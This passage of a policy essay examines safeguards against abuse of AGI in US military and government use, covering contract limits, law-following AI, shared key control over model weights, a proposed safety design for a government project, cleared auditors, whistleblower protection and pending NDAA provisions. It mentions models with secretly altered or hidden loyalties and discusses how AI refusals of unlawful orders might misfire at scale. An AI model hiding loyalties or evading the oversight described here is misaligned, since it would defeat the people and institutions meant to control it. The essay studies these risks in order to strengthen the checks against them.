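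Companies' internal checks have a poor record against a popular leader. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The staff may have been right to support him, but the board had the formal power to remove him and could not keep him out. Opponents of military work rely on employees as a check, and in this case the employees sided with the chief executive.

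Presidents can also weaken these checks. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026, while the board was reportedly preparing to remove him over a security scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance had pressed its directors. Nvidia isn't usually considered a frontier developer, but a president could do the same for the head of one.

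The risk that AGI is abused depends partly on whether the state and the company can restrain each other. Suppose, for illustration, that a given president and a given chief executive each have a 5% chance of being willing to abuse it. If either could do so alone, the chance of abuse is just under 10%. If each could stop the other, both would have to be willing, and the chance falls to 0.25%, provided their intentions are unrelated. If they are allies, it may be close to 5%. So neither nationalisation nor a completely independent company is very attractive. Each side should be able to see enough of what the other is doing to object in time, without becoming its partner.

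### Contract limits

A contract can rule out particular uses without a new law, but it binds only the agency that signs it. It doesn't restrain the company's leaders, who can also agree to drop a limit when they want the business.

Conditions are also hard to enforce, because a developer sees little of what happens on a classified network and can do little about a breach except withhold its next model. Contracts could make enforcement easier by requiring the agency to keep logs and show them to an outside inspector. Publishing the limits would also help, and an enemy would probably gain little from learning, for example, that the Pentagon isn't allowed to spy on Americans.

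### Models that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors, proposes a different kind of limit. AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government would obey the people they work for only within the law. This is meant to prevent "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their bosses and will commit crimes for them. An agent would check instructions against a broad set of rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse any that would break them. Older proposals required translating laws into computer code, but current models can read ordinary legal language.

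Law-following AI partly answers Luckey's objection, because legislators set the limits rather than the developer. It could also restrain the company's leaders, as long as they don't keep an unrestricted copy for themselves.

If a developer requires its model to refuse illegal orders, it must decide whose reading of the law the model should follow. In 2002, a memo by US Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that interrogators could do many things most other lawyers considered torture. The department withdrew the memo two years later. A model that deferred to the government's lawyers would have accepted their definition, while one that relied on its own reading would have overruled them. A reasonable compromise is for the model to refuse only clear violations and send doubtful cases to someone outside the chain of command.

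Even a very accurate model would refuse many lawful instructions. Suppose an agency gives its AI agents a million instructions a day, of which 100 are unlawful. If the model refuses 95 of those and wrongly refuses one in every 1,000 lawful instructions, it makes about 1,000 mistaken refusals a day, and fewer than one refusal in ten is correct. Officials would soon demand a way to override refusals, and would use it out of habit.

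American law currently discourages developers from building models that refuse illegal orders. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory push updates to it, and also counted Claude's past refusals against the company. On that reasoning, building a model that refuses illegal orders might give the Pentagon grounds to exclude the developer. A statute requiring government AI to follow the law would remove the problem.

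Someone also has to check that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. Auditors could compute a short string of characters, called a *hash*, from the tested model's weights. Any change to the weights would change the hash, so a matching hash on the classified network would show that nobody had retrained the model. It would not reveal a loyalty that the developer had hidden in the model from the start.

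### Shared control over access and training

No one person should be able to copy, retrain or redirect an AGI. One safeguard is to divide the digital key to the weights among five people and require any three to agree before it can be used. If each keyholder has a 20% chance of going along with an abuse, independently of the others, the chance that at least three would is about 6%. This protection mostly disappears if the president picks all five for their loyalty, so the keyholders need to come from different places, such as the company, a court and both parties in Congress.

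Requiring several keyholders to approve a decision is slower than letting one person decide, which matters in a war. But the keyholders would only need to approve changes to the model's training, its instructions and the systems it can reach, not each use of it.

### A design for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should build AGI itself, but works out how to make such a project safer. She wants its leaders to keep measuring how hard alignment is, to stay willing to give up the race, and to plan from the start for what happens after AGI. She proposes seven safety features:

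- **Reporting.** Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever training grew past a set amount, and when a model showed a listed capability. Urgent warnings would travel by something like CRITIC, an intelligence alert system that cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
- **Pauses.** Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run for a short time, with more senior approval for longer stops. The president could halt one too.
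- **A board.** Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training and internal use of the largest models.
- **Audit and risk monitoring.** One team would look for flaws in the safety methods, possibly under a special inspector general, while another estimated the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- **Intelligence and crisis planning.** A separate office would track China's progress, so that the people building AGI could not exaggerate the threat, and would prepare for crises such as stolen weights or a coup from inside the project.
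- **Verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check that countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, perhaps through controls built into chips.
- **Limits on automated research.** The board would decide how much AI could speed up the project's own work. If research went 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

The teams would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence, before training a model, after main training, before using it internally and before giving it access to new systems. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would probably delay AGI.

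These are good protections against an AI that nobody controls, but they do much less to stop people from using an AI they control to seize power. Hastings-Woodhouse places the concentration of power outside her scope. Her board would judge only technical safety, so a model that reliably obeyed a would-be dictator could pass every checkpoint. Her plan for responding to an internal coup relies on emergency shutdowns or military intervention, which won't help if the commander-in-chief is leading the coup.

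The board's independence is also in doubt. Hastings-Woodhouse would model its appointments on those of bodies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members need Senate approval. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

### Auditors and staff who speak up

Evaluators inside a company can watch how it trains a model but may never see how an army uses it. An agency's inspectors can see that use but may know little about the training. Someone cleared to see both would have the best chance of noticing if the model in use behaves differently from the one that was tested.

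Cleared auditors are vulnerable because the executive branch decides who has a clearance. Judges have rarely second-guessed clearance decisions since a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, so a president could remove an auditor by revoking their clearance. Inspectors general have more formal protection. In September 2025 a federal judge found that Trump had broken the law by dismissing several without the required notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate them.

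Staff can sometimes report what auditors miss. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a channel that has to resolve complaints, not just record them. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally including people from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews technical objections. An AGI project could keep objectors anonymous by letting a representative argue their case.

The legal protection for people who use such channels is patchy. A 2013 law, permanent since 2016, protects defence contractors' staff who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer who thinks a model might be hiding something could struggle to show that the danger was specific. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. It would also make sense for the law to name unlawful surveillance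 and secret changes to a model's loyalties, since these might not look like threats to public safety. Reporting works only while people still do enough of the work to see what is going on.

### What Congress is considering

The National Defense Authorization Act, which sets US defence policy each year, is the most likely route for new rules on military AI. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 on 22 July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the vote as 216 to 212, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219 to 206. The Senate's version has been stalled since a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, so staff of the two armed services committees are negotiating a compromise.

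The Senate committee's text would require people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Operators would have to be able to intervene in or stop autonomous weapons, and there would have to be records of how those weapons chose their targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses, and AI could never be allowed to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But the Arms Control Association points out that the office responsible for testing these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, and that the text is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic bills. The text therefore deals mainly with AI in weapons, and much less with the risk of a president using AI against citizens.

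The House bill would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and flaws across the Pentagon. It would also create a "rapid deployment framework" to get new models approved and into use faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reports that the Senate committee's proposals would restrict the Pentagon's direct investments in companies, create an oversight board and require briefings.

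In early December negotiators expected to release the final text within days. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had agreed to include tougher limits on chip sales to China. It was still unclear whether the rules on autonomous weapons would survive. If Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, the bills expire. The weapons rules might well return, because the Senate text follows a bill by Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and Reed is in line to chair the armed services committee once the Democrats take over.

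The new majorities may go further. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to require more reporting of safety incidents, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. But Trump could veto it. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

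Congress can investigate without the president's signature, and Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House committee, has promised to examine contracts with private companies. Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of investigative requests from Congress and work with it on them, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026). That would warn the administration of what a developer was about to disclose.

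### How the safeguards compare

| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Who can remove it | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract limits | The agency that signs | The agency and the company together, or either by ending the contract | Hardly, while the terms and the use are both secret |
| Law-following AI | Everyone who gives that model orders | Anyone able to retrain or replace it | Partly, by testing it and checking its hash |
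| Shared control | Each keyholder, including company leaders and officials | Enough keyholders acting together, or someone who appoints them all | Yes, if some keyholders are outsiders |
| Cleared auditors | The company and the agency, if the auditors have access to both | The president, by withdrawing clearances or dismissing inspectors | Only through what the auditors may publish |
| Protected reporting | Managers and officials who might retaliate | Congress by repeal, or an administration that doesn't enforce it | Partly, through court cases and testimony to Congress |
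| Legislation | Companies, agencies and the president | Congress or the courts, and in practice a president who ignores it | The text, yes, but compliance in secret programmes only through auditors and courts |

A president could remove or get around nearly all of these safeguards, but he would usually have to do it before he had lasting power, while other people could still stop him. It therefore helps if removing a safeguard alerts those people. If a court and both parties in Congress automatically learned when a model's hash changed or an auditor lost her clearance, a president could still retrain the model to obey only him, but he couldn't do it secretly.
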